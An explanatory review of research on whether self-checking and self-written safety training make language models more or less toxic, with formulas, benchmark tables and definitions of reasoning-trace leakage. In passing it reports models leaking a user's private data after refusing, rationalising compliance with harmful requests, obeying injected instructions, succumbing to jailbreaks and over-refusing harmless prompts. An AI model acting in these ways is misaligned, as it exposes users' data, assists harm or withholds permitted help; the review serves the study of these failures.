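# Whether Safety Self-Supervision Can Make Language Models More Toxic, and How Leakage from Their Reasoning Is Measured

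## What safety self-supervision, toxicity and reasoning leakage mean

Safety self-supervision is any safety method that uses a language model's own judgements or outputs to correct its behaviour. The model may check its reply for problems before the user sees it, or its developers may train it on safe examples that it wrote itself. Much of the appeal is that both approaches require far less human labelling. The risk is that a model that almost never produced abusive language now has to write about such language to avoid it, and some of that language may end up in the reply.

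In an invented example, a shop's support assistant receives a complaint about a late parcel and writes a harmless draft that apologises for the delay and says the parcel should come on Thursday. The shop's instructions tell the model to check for insults before it sends anything, so it lists words it must avoid, including "idiot". It then revises the draft and sends the customer its final answer: "Nobody here thinks you are an idiot, and your parcel should arrive on Thursday." The reasoning trace is everything the model wrote before the final answer, including the draft and the list.

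*On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) uses the term "self-doubt" for a non-toxic response that a later round of self-correction turns toxic. The repair rate is the share of toxic outputs that a defence turns clean, and the spoil rate is the share of clean outputs that it turns toxic. If one output in a hundred is toxic, a defence with a perfect repair rate and a 2% spoil rate cleans that one but turns about two others toxic. So the danger of increasing toxicity overall is greatest for a clean model, one whose measured toxicity is close to zero before the defence is added.

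### Checking while answering, and learning from self-written examples

At answering time, the usual method is self-reflection or self-critique. For detoxification, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) prompts a model to complete a sentence with non-toxic content, then to evaluate the toxicity of its completion and write a less toxic one. A reminder is a simpler method that uses a single instruction before the answer. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tests one that tells the model to verify, before responding, that its answer adopts no injected preference or instruction, meaning one that someone has slipped into its input. These methods don't change the model itself. A reasoning model, which writes a trace before it answers, can do the check inside that trace.

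In training, the model writes safety examples and developers adjust its parameters using them, so that it should behave well later without a check. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), for instance, has models produce detoxified datasets from 3,000 toxic prompts. A bad revision in a training set could affect many replies, rather than just the one it would spoil at answering time.

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, first asked whether a model can recognise toxic text. They showed it a passage, asked whether the passage contained, say, a threat, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The answers from GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, matched those of an automatic classifier 72.7% of the time on average across six attributes such as toxicity and profanity. The smallest model they tried did no better than chance.

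Their self-debiasing method uses that ability while the model writes. For each possible next word, the algorithm computes two probabilities, one from the ordinary prompt and one from the same prompt preceded by a line saying that the text contains the unwanted attribute. If the added line makes a word more likely, the algorithm multiplies the word's ordinary probability by *e* to the power *λΔ*, where *Δ* is the first probability minus the second and *λ* sets the strength. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With *λ* at 100, the share of GPT2-XL's continuations that the classifier marked as toxic fell from 61.1% to 29.5% on 1,225 especially provocative prompts. On a sample of 100 prompts, the share that human raters judged toxic fell from 39.0% to 19.7%.

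In one of the first papers on self-supervised detoxification, Schick and colleagues argued against simply asking a model for clean text. Their reasoning is directly relevant to the parcel case. Someone who reads "The following text is not racist" expects the text to have something to do with racism, since otherwise nobody would bother to say so. Schick and colleagues expected language models to continue the text accordingly, though they offered this as an argument, not an experimental result.

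The critique-and-revision loop comes from *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Their model answered a prompt designed to provoke harm, criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then rewrote the answer. It went through four rounds of criticism and revision for each of 182,831 prompts. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the underlying model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. In a further stage, a model judged which of two answers was less harmful, and the researchers used those judgements as the reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to favour outputs that score well.

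On inspection, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, even though Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. A model can evidently use a poor critique to improve a bad answer. These experiments were not designed to test whether a poor critique can make a good answer worse. The starting assistant had been trained only to be helpful, and its first answers to the provoking prompts were typically harmful and toxic. GPT2-XL did no better on the prompts that Schick and colleagues used. Because so many of the original answers were bad, the overall results would hardly have changed if revision had made a modest share of the good ones worse.

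### Toxicity is narrower than harmfulness

Toxicity here means rude, hateful, threatening or abusive language. Harmfulness means content that helps someone do damage or breaks a safety policy. Polite instructions for poisoning a meal are harmful but may contain no toxic words. An insult to a customer is toxic, and a strict policy may count it as harmful too.

Many related studies measure safety in general rather than toxicity specifically. The critique request in *Constitutional AI* lists "toxic" alongside other categories, including dangerous and illegal content. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, score outputs on twenty principles that range from physical harm to intellectual property and environmental safety. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measure safety and toxicity separately. For safety they use the attack success rate, the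 share of harmful requests with which a model complies, and for toxicity they use a separate set of prompts and a language classifier. They also found that model developers' reports commonly test safety but largely omit toxicity. A method can therefore have good published safety results that don't cover abusive language. It can also achieve those results through over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

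### How researchers score toxicity

The standard test needs prompts, a classifier and a way to summarise the scores. The prompts usually come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. The model receives the first half and continues it. About 22,000 of these openings are toxic, but the non-toxic ones are more interesting for testing a clean model.

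The classifier is usually the Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and counted a continuation as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more.

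Three summaries are in common use:

- Mean toxicity is the average score over all outputs.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst output for each prompt and averages those worst scores over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one output reaches 0.5.

Suppose one prompt yields outputs with toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and another yields 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Mean toxicity is 0.25, expected maximum toxicity is 0.5, and toxicity probability is 50%. The same six outputs can therefore seem more or less toxic depending on which metric is reported.

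The last two figures also rise with the number of outputs sampled, because each additional output is another chance to get a toxic one. GPT-2 with no prompt had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. Recent papers often sample far fewer. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) takes the maximum and the mean over three completions, so its maximum is not comparable with one from the 2020 paper.

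When toxicity is low, the summary measures can disagree widely. In the datasets from *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, ordinary self-correction by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, left 0.15% of texts toxic, yet the worst text scored 58.8%. How clean a model looks also depends on the prompts. The ordinary instruction-tuned models that Kini and colleagues used as baselines had an expected toxicity of 17.72% under a neutral system prompt, but the roughly 1,200 test prompts came from the toxic part of the collection. The result therefore doesn't show how toxic the models would be on ordinary requests, such as one about a late parcel.

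### The end of Perspective

As of early December 2026, Perspective still works. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until 31 December 2026, accepted new usage requests only until February, and offers no direct help with migration. The closure matters because many AI developers and researchers have relied on Perspective. In *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager told the business newsletter Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

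No replacement has taken over. Hartmann and colleagues go through the main candidates:

| Tool | What it offers | Main drawback for comparing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open classifier for seven languages | Its training data come from Jigsaw's competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free service with thirteen fixed categories | The model behind the name may change |
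| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that apply a written policy | Whoever writes the policy sets the definition |

They recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose version researchers can specify. Researchers could never specify a version of Perspective, because Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Saglam and Kalogerias reran and rescored every baseline in their comparison for this reason. Even setting aside the classifier's ordinary errors, an older toxicity figure is therefore safe to compare only with others scored at the same time.

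Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so most of a long reasoning trace would have gone unscored unless researchers split it into pieces.

### Two opposite events under one name

Papers on reasoning models use the word "leak" both when bad content in the reasoning trace reaches the final answer and when it stays in the trace and the final answer is clean. Li and colleagues use it in the second sense. In one of their examples, a reasoning model from the developers of GLM-Z1-9B was asked how to cook poison into food. It considered dosage, taste and detection in its trace and then refused. The privacy literature uses the word in both senses. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) applies it to personal data that appear in a trace and to trace text that ends up in an answer. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-R1 refused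 to give a user's age, then started reasoning again in the answer itself and wrote the age there.

The terms below apply from here on. "Bad" stands for toxic or harmful, depending on what a study measured.

| Term | Trace | Final answer | Name in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Bad | Bad | Unsafe |
| Trace-only exposure | Bad | Clean | Leak |
| Answer-only harm | Clean | Bad | Escape |

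Carry-over describes only where content appeared, so it does not establish that the trace caused the answer. The parcel case was carry-over because the insult appeared in the trace and then in the reply. If the model had written the same list but sent its original draft, the case would have been trace-only exposure.

Other papers define leakage differently, so a leakage rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the paper counted. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, which concerns confidential records, calls a disclosure in the visible answer an "answer leak", one that occurs only in the reasoning a "hidden leak", and either of them "exposure". Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, count personal data in either place as a leak, so their totals do not separate refusals that reveal the data only in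 the reasoning from answers that disclose it openly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses "Chain-of-Thought Leakage" to describe the style of an answer, so an answer that contains "let me think" counts even if its content is harmless.

How much trace-only exposure matters depends on who can read the trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) found that DeepSeek Chat, Mistral Le Chat and xAI's Grok also displayed reasoning to users as of October 2025. Other providers hold it back at least some of the time. When Ahrend and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 for its reasoning steps, 35% of the replies included a statement that the model could not share them. Otroshi Shahreza points out that logs may keep a trace even when it is hidden from the user, and that some developer interfaces may feed it back into the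 next turn of the conversation, where a clean answer is no longer enough to contain the problem.

Researchers disagree about how self-checking and visible reasoning affect a clean model. Some think self-checking helps because a model can recognise toxic text it would otherwise have let through. Others think it can backfire, as it did for injected content in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, where a self-reflection instruction raised contamination of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 70% to 80%. A third view is that visible reasoning changes little, since a model may reach much the same answer whatever its trace contains.

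## The case that self-checking makes models less toxic

The case for self-checking is that a language model can often recognise toxic text better than it can avoid writing it. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time while also following the user's request. When it reviews a draft, it has the text in front of it and only has to judge whether that text is toxic. If its judgement is usually correct, self-checking can reduce toxicity by using an ability the model already has.

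*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) gives perhaps the clearest demonstration. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no extensive safety training, gave violating answers to 96.15% of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The rate fell to 16.79% when the researchers interrupted the model once per answer, asked it whether its text so far was harmless or harmful, and discarded text it judged harmful. They had not changed the model's parameters, so it could already tell harmful text from harmless text.

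Self-checking lowers overall toxicity only when *r* × *b* is greater than *s* × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of outputs that are toxic beforehand, *r* is the share of those that it repairs, and *s* is the share of clean outputs that it makes toxic. If *r* is 75%, toxicity falls with any *s* below 75% when half the outputs start out toxic, but *s* must be below about 0.76% when only 1% do. Most of the evidence for self-checking comes from models whose outputs often needed repair. The few models that started out nearly clean were tested for harmful compliance, and none of the studies below reports a test of toxic language on a model shown to be clean beforehand.

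### A second look compared with a warning

An early study had already raised doubts about how much of the benefit comes from the model rechecking its answer. In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) had three small models translate French sentences into English. The models were supposed to refuse sentences that contained offensive language. For the main test, the researchers kept 445 offensive sentences that all three models had translated anyway, along with 482 harmless ones, so 48% of each model's starting answers were unsafe.

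Each model then reflected on its translation and could withdraw it. With the best of seven reflection prompts, GPT-4o-mini withdrew 75.8% of the unsafe translations and kept 97.8% of the safe ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash withdrew only 36.3% of the unsafe ones. Llama 3.2 3B withdrew more safe translations without becoming much safer. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on how the prompt was worded.

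The researchers also tried a safety prompt without reflection, which told the model to screen the French sentence without showing it a translation. This caught unsafe content just as well. Reflection improved the treatment of harmless sentences, of which GPT-4o-mini had kept only 82.9% under the simpler prompt, but Gemini did better without reflection. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that translating distracts a model from safety and that reflection restores its attention. If so, a plain warning seems to restore it too, at least for detecting unsafe content. The models in this test could only withdraw a translation, not rewrite it, so a clean answer could not become a toxic one.

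### Repeated self-correction

Rewriting, which is what most people mean by self-correction, is riskier. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested ten rounds of it on Zephyr-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the open model Mistral 7B. They first prompted the model for a non-toxic completion of an opening from *RealToxicityPrompts*, then asked for a less toxic version in each later round, keeping the whole conversation in context.

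Toxicity, as scored by Perspective, fell over the first rounds and levelled off by about the sixth. The researchers plot this fall without stating the starting or final score, so readers can't tell whether Zephyr-7B was clean at the start. The openings were toxic themselves or liable to draw toxic completions, so the test shows how the model behaves when provoked. The average also doesn't show how many clean completions turned toxic along the way, a change other researchers have counted.

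They explain the levelling off using two measurements. The first tracks what they call the "latent concept", the moral orientation of the text the model is processing. To measure it, they trained a simple classifier on toxic and non-toxic comments and checked how closely the model's internal activations lined up with the classifier's non-toxic direction. The second is uncertainty, or how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it responds to the same input repeatedly. Over successive rounds, the activations settled and the uncertainty fell. They argue that each instruction steers the model towards the non-toxic concept, which narrows the range of likely answers until one rewrite hardly differs from the next.

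With only two concepts, non-toxic (*C*₊) and toxic (*C*₋), the probability of an answer *y* after the conversation *x* is:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *C*₊, *x*) *p*(*C*₊ | *x*) + *p*(*y* | *C*₋, *x*) *p*(*C*₋ | *x*)

As *p*(*C*₊ | *x*) grows, the first term dominates. To test the link, the researchers took two rounds from each conversation and used the shift in activations between them to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen. The prediction was right 83.18% of the time on average, which supports an association between activations and uncertainty but doesn't establish the direction of cause.

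A further experiment suggests that a model's activations can converge on toxicity as well as away from it, depending on the instructions it repeatedly receives. When Liu, Mao and colleagues asked for more toxic completions in every round, the activations still settled, but on the toxic side. When they made such requests only at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations turned more toxic at once, despite the good instructions in between. Even ten rounds of good instructions therefore offer little protection against a single bad one.

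*On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, an earlier version of the work, explains mathematically why the first instruction matters most and later rounds add so little. It starts with the probability that the conversation evokes the non-toxic concept after the first instruction. Each further round multiplies this probability by *c*ᵢ*c*ᵧ, where *c*ᵢ and *c*ᵧ are the probabilities that an instruction and a reply evoke the concept. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the factor is 0.72, and six more rounds leave about 14% of the original effect.

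The conclusion is plausible, but the derivation is weak. It treats the question, the instructions and the replies as independent, although each reply depends on what came before it. It also has the non-toxic concept's probability approach zero while staying higher than the toxic concept's. That can't be right if these are the only two concepts, because their probabilities should add up to one.

### Checking during generation

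Progressive Self-Reflection, the method of Phan and colleagues, doesn't wait for a finished draft. It works as follows:

1. The software pauses the model every 32 tokens.
2. It adds a line that begins "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful", then repeats the text so far and ends with "is".
3. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
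4. If "harmless" is at least as likely, it removes the added line and the model carries on.
5. Otherwise it goes back to the last checkpoint that passed, and the model tries again from there or gives a safe fallback answer.

This design avoids the problem in the parcel case because the model never writes about the bad content. The software reads two probabilities, and nothing from the check appears in the answer.

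The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the safety-trained version of the model. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of answers that violated safety rules, and the last two give accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on exam questions from many subjects (MMLU). HExPHI gives the model a harmful opening to continue, and the language games disguise a harmful request as play.

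| Checkpoints | HExPHI | Language games | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.47 | 88.62 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 79.82 | 60.80 |
| 1 | 11.11 | 85.20 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 79.33 | 60.92 |
| 2 | 9.85 | 81.87 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 79.22 | 61.01 |
| 4 | 7.27 | 73.87 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 78.84 | 60.00 |
| 8 | 6.57 | 60.27 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 81.67 | 60.92 |
| No limit | 5.86 | 46.22 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 80.69 | 61.19 |

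On HExPHI, a single check produced most of the improvement. The language games were much harder, and almost half of the answers still violated the rules with unlimited checks. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this is because the method can only catch what the model itself recognises as harmful. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks changed by less than two percentage points in either direction.

The AdvBench and JailbreakBench results come closest in this literature to testing self-checking on a model that is already well behaved, and both improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, also began near zero on AdvBench, at 0.96%. Two checkpoints left that rate unchanged, and unlimited checking lowered it to 0.77%. So a self-check need not make a well-behaved model worse. But the changes are tiny. AdvBench has about 500 harmful requests, so Llama went from about four violations per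 run to two or three. These tests also measure compliance with harmful requests, and a method that deletes text and tries again has fewer ways to introduce an insult than one that asks for a critique and a rewrite.

Self-checking also did fairly well compared with separate safety classifiers. On HExPHI, unlimited self-checks cut the violation rate of the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 34.85% to 7.88%, while Llama Guard cut it to 11.21% and Nvidia's NemoGuard to 9.39%. NemoGuard did better on some of the other tests, but it requires running a second model with 8 billion parameters.

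Self-checking slows a model down, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks each prompt needs. With this network, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 4,000 seconds on a set of harmless dialogues, and an attack that supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 8% of the time. With one fixed check per prompt, the model took 4,822 seconds and the attack succeeded 10% of the time.

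### Training on self-written refusals

Training offers a way to avoid paying for a check on every answer. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, work with reasoning models, whose training in mathematics and code can erode the safety training they had before. Their hypothesis is that such a model can still identify a harmful request, but that its tendency to follow instructions hides this. ThinkSafe tries to bring the ability out and make it the default:

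1. A line placed before each harmful prompt tells the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes a reasoning trace and a refusal.
2. The model answers harmless prompts in the usual way, so that the training data also contain ordinary help.
3. Llama Guard 3 screens all the responses, and the researchers discard those it labels unsafe.
4. They train the original model on what remains, with the added line removed.

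The prompts come from an existing dataset called SafeChain. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All seven gave harmful responses at the start. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.44% to 40.37% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, and from 35.05% to 9.14% for Qwen3-8B. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it fell from 52.33% to 27.08%. The lowest starting rate was 4.47%, for Qwen3-8B on a test named StrongReject, and it fell to 0.32%. But the same model started at 38.35% on a set of jailbreak prompts.

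These gains came with only small losses elsewhere. Qwen3-8B refused 1.20% of harmless prompts, up from 0.40%, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 76.08% to 78.42%. Qwen3-0.6B's score on the same tests fell by about one point.

Self-written data didn't help on its own, however. In a comparison without the refusal line, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if Llama Guard passed all five. Qwen3-8B's safety average, which combines harmful responses with over-refusal, got slightly worse, rising from 19.6% to 21.3%. With the refusal line, it fell to 4.5%. The version without the line probably didn't help because the filter mostly kept prompts that the model could already handle. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing five times in a row.

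Including reasoning traces in the refusals also usually made the models safer. When Lee and colleagues removed the traces before training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's safety average was 44.4%, compared with 29.5% when they were left in (lower is safer). Qwen3-0.6B was an exception, and was slightly safer without the traces. Both versions train a model to refuse, with or without reasoning first, whereas some other methods train a model to recover after its reasoning has turned unsafe.

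All the ThinkSafe figures for harmful responses come from Llama Guard 3, which also selected the training data. Any kind of harm it misses could therefore go unnoticed in both the training data and the trained models' responses.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

ThinkSafe trains on a fixed set of texts written before training starts. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this puts too little emphasis on the tokens that decide whether the model complies or refuses. Those tokens mostly fall within the first ten or so, at words such as "Sure" and "Here", yet ordinary training weights every token in the example equally.

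In their method, the model being trained (the student) answers a prompt by itself. A frozen copy of the same model (the teacher) reads the same prompt with an added safety instruction, and at each point in the student's answer it supplies the probabilities that it would give to the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For a prompt *q*, an instruction *c* and the answer so far *y*, the quantity to reduce at each token is:

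*D*( *p*_teacher(· | *c*, *q*, *y*) ‖ *p*_student(· | *q*, *y*) )

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, the researchers used an equal mixture of this divergence and its reverse. The student learns little where it already agrees with the teacher, so training concentrates on the tokens where the safety instruction makes a difference. For harmless prompts, the teacher gets a different instruction, which discourages needless refusal.

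The table gives the percentages of harmful responses on HarmBench and of refusals on a set of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues retrained ThinkSafe by updating all of the model's parameters, which made it stronger than in the original paper. Their starting rates also differ from those of Lee and colleagues (83.20% and 68.44% for the same Qwen3-0.6B), so the figures can be compared only within each paper.

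| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: ThinkSafe | Harmful: on-policy | Refused: before | Refused: ThinkSafe | Refused: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.20 | 7.58 | 4.42 | 0.20 | 24.44 | 7.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.00 | 8.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 7.62 | 20.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.70 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.50 | 14.92 | 11.27 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 88.20 | 39.92 | 25.00 | 0.50 | 26.98 | 8.73 |
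| R1-Distill-8B | 70.80 | 8.42 | 4.75 | 0.50 | 14.60 | 8.10 |

Every model gave some harmful responses on HarmBench before training. The lowest starting rate on any of the harmfulness tests was Qwen3-8B's on StrongReject, which fell from 5.30% to 0.85%. The reductions are large, but some came with a lot of over-refusal. Qwen3-1.7B refused none of the harmless prompts before training and about a fifth of them afterward.

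A low average attack success rate can also hide vulnerabilities. After on-policy training, human-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against Qwen3-8B in only 0.70% of attempts, but at least one of those prompts worked for 61.60% of the harmful behaviours tested.

Fu and colleagues chose the teacher's instruction by testing 30 candidates and measuring the "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful prompts for which an instruction turned an unsafe response into a safe one. A higher flip rate was associated with a safer student in all three models they examined. The flip rate does not include safe responses that an instruction turned unsafe. That omission hardly matters when the starting rate of unsafe responses is 83%, but in a clean model, where that rate is near zero, newly unsafe responses could outnumber the repaired ones.

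### Moving the judgement into pretraining

Self-Improving Pretraining applies the same idea much earlier, while a model is still learning from raw text. It is the only one of the three training methods with results on toxicity prompts. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a model is given the first part of a document and writes 16 continuations of 128 tokens each. A judge scores these and the document's original continuation for safety and quality. Training then makes the best-scoring text more likely and the worst less likely. Because the first part is kept even when it is unsafe, the model gets practice at continuing unsafe passages safely, which it wouldn't get if developers deleted bad documents.

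The model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on text from the RedPajama web collection, filtered to include particularly unsafe content. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged safe. Toxigen is a set of statements about minority groups.

| Training | RealToxicityPrompts | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.1 | 80.1 |
| Further ordinary pretraining | 87.1 | 82.0 |
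| Self-Improving Pretraining | 96.0 | 93.1 |

The new method cut the rate of unsafe outputs from 11.9% to 4.0% on *RealToxicityPrompts* and from 19.9% to 6.9% on Toxigen. Ordinary pretraining on the same data raised the *RealToxicityPrompts* rate to 12.9%. Cleaner data alone made almost no difference. Further ordinary pretraining on SlimPajama, a more heavily filtered collection, moved the average score over five safety tests from 76.9 to 77.0, compared with 91.1 for the new method.

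These results strongly support the claim that judging text can teach a model to write better text, but they are weaker evidence that a model can do this with its own judgement. The judge was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model that had already had safety training. Tan and colleagues call the process self-improving because the judge would typically come from the previous generation of the same line of models.

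They also trained the model without the judge, on a single continuation of its own. Its safety average rose to 99.5, the highest score in that set of experiments, but the model had collapsed into writing meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its continuations of ordinary text beat the original model's in only 2% of comparisons.

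## The case that self-checking can make a clean model more toxic

The case against self-checking uses the same comparison between repaired and spoiled outputs as the case for it, but applies it to a model with very little left to repair. Toxicity after the defence is:

*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*s*

As before, *b* is the share of outputs that are toxic before the defence is applied, *r* is the repair rate and *s* is the spoil rate. The first term is the share of outputs that are toxic and that the defence misses, and the second is the share that are clean and that it spoils. The defence increases toxicity whenever *b* is below the break-even point, *s*/(*r* + *s*).

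The table shows what happens with a repair rate of 80% and a spoil rate of 1%. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| Toxic before | Missed | Spoiled | Toxic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.95% | 1.95% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The same defence removes about three-quarters of the toxicity from the worst model and more than doubles it in the cleanest. The break-even point is a starting toxicity rate of about 1.2%. A perfect repair rate would lower it only to 1.0%, while halving the spoil rate would lower it to 0.6%.

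More rounds of checking don't help a clean model either, as long as the two rates stay the same. A second round would take the worst model from 4.8% to 1.9% and the cleanest from 1.1% to 1.2%. Both approach the break-even point from opposite sides without passing it. This could be one reason toxicity levelled off in the ten-round experiment by Liu, Mao and colleagues.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a clean model turns clean outputs toxic as often as a toxic model does. Whatever makes its first drafts clean should make its revisions clean too. If the model ignored the check and wrote a new answer, a few clean drafts would become toxic by chance and most toxic ones would become clean, but overall toxicity would stay the same. For toxicity to rise, the model has to be more likely to write something toxic under a safety check than without one, and that needs an explanation.

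### How a check might spoil a clean answer

The explanation for the parcel case is that a check puts toxic words into the model's context, which makes them more likely to appear in the answer. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* gives a similar example, in which GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence that contained a vulgar insult. Asked to evaluate its completion, the model correctly identified and quoted the insult, then wrote a supposedly less toxic version that contained the same word. The toxicity score was above 0.8 for the first completion and still above 0.7 after seven rounds. The model could evidently identify a toxic word and still fail to remove it, though this was partly because the instructions required the final sentence to include the original prompt.

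A model may also repeat toxic text to reject it. If the shop's assistant writes "I have taken out the word 'idiot'", it has done what the shop asked, but the customer still reads the insult. A classifier may count that reply as toxic, so a measured rise in toxicity can include replies meant to be polite.

Asking a model to check its answer can also imply that the answer is wrong. The same researcher asked GPT-3.5 a trick question about why Canada is part of the United Kingdom, and it correctly chose the answer that Canada is independent. When asked to evaluate the facts, it apologised and switched to the answer that Canada is part of the United Kingdom, while explaining in the same reply that it isn't. It returned to the right answer after another check, then gave a different wrong answer after the next. A similar failure involving toxicity would be an assistant that checks for abuse, mistakes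 an annoyed customer for an abusive one, and replies with a rebuke. The over-refusal that Fu and colleagues measured suggests that a model which mistakes a harmless prompt for a hostile one will more often refuse than rebuke the user, and a refusal is unhelpful but rarely toxic.

The last explanation is that the same model writes and checks the answer. If it doesn't recognise a slur while writing, it probably won't recognise it while checking. It may even reason its way to a justification, as in *Self-Jailbreaking*, where models justified complying with harmful requests by assuming that the user meant well. But shared errors mostly explain why a check fails to fix a bad answer. They explain why a clean answer becomes toxic only if the check gives the model another chance to make the error.

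### Direct tests are scarce

A direct test would add a self-supervised defence to a clean model and count how many outputs became more toxic and how many became less toxic. There is little evidence of this kind, and the closest results come from models that were far from clean.

*On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* counted both increases and decreases in toxicity. GPT-3.5 completed especially provocative openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and then corrected itself seven times. After one correction, its mean toxicity fell from 0.31 to 0.18 with nearly deterministic sampling, and from 0.27 to 0.17 with more random sampling. About 70% of the completions scored lower than before, and about 10% scored higher. In later rounds, when the text was already cleaner, the share that scored higher grew but always stayed below the share that scored lower.

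That growth is roughly what the arithmetic predicts. The 70% and 10% figures can't be used in the formula to calculate a break-even point (they would give 12.5%), because neither is a repair rate or a spoil rate. The experiment counted any rise in a completion's score, however small, and a rise from 0.05 to 0.08 doesn't make a clean answer toxic. It is also not entirely clear from the paper what text Perspective scored. In one example, the score fell to 0.1 after the first correction, although the corrected sentence still opened with the prompt's obscenity.

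The correction prompt may have made spoiling more likely by asking for a new, less toxic completion every time, even when the draft was already clean. The prompt for factual questions, by contrast, told the model to keep an answer if it found no errors in it. A model that rewrites only the drafts it objects to risks spoiling far fewer clean ones. If it wrongly objected to 5% of clean drafts and turned 2% of those toxic, the spoil rate would be 0.1%.

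### Training on detoxifying text

The best example of a defence that made the cleanest model worse comes from training. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, used GPT-2 XL to write text that would make language models less toxic:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, which gave them a toxic twin of the original.
2. They generated new text from the tokens that the original model found more likely than the twin did. To keep the text readable, they ruled out any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the original model's first choice.
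3. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and several other models on 640 of these texts, each up to 256 tokens long.

The second step gives each text *x* a score:

score(*x*) = log *p*_original(*x*) − log *p*_toxic(*x*)

If the two models' parameters are close, this score is approximately −*τ* · ∇ log *p*_original(*x*), where *τ* is the toxic twin's parameters minus the original's, and the gradient is the direction in which training on *x* moves the original model. A high score means training on the text moves the model away from its toxic twin. The texts needn't mention toxicity, and the published samples read like ordinary news stories and blog posts.

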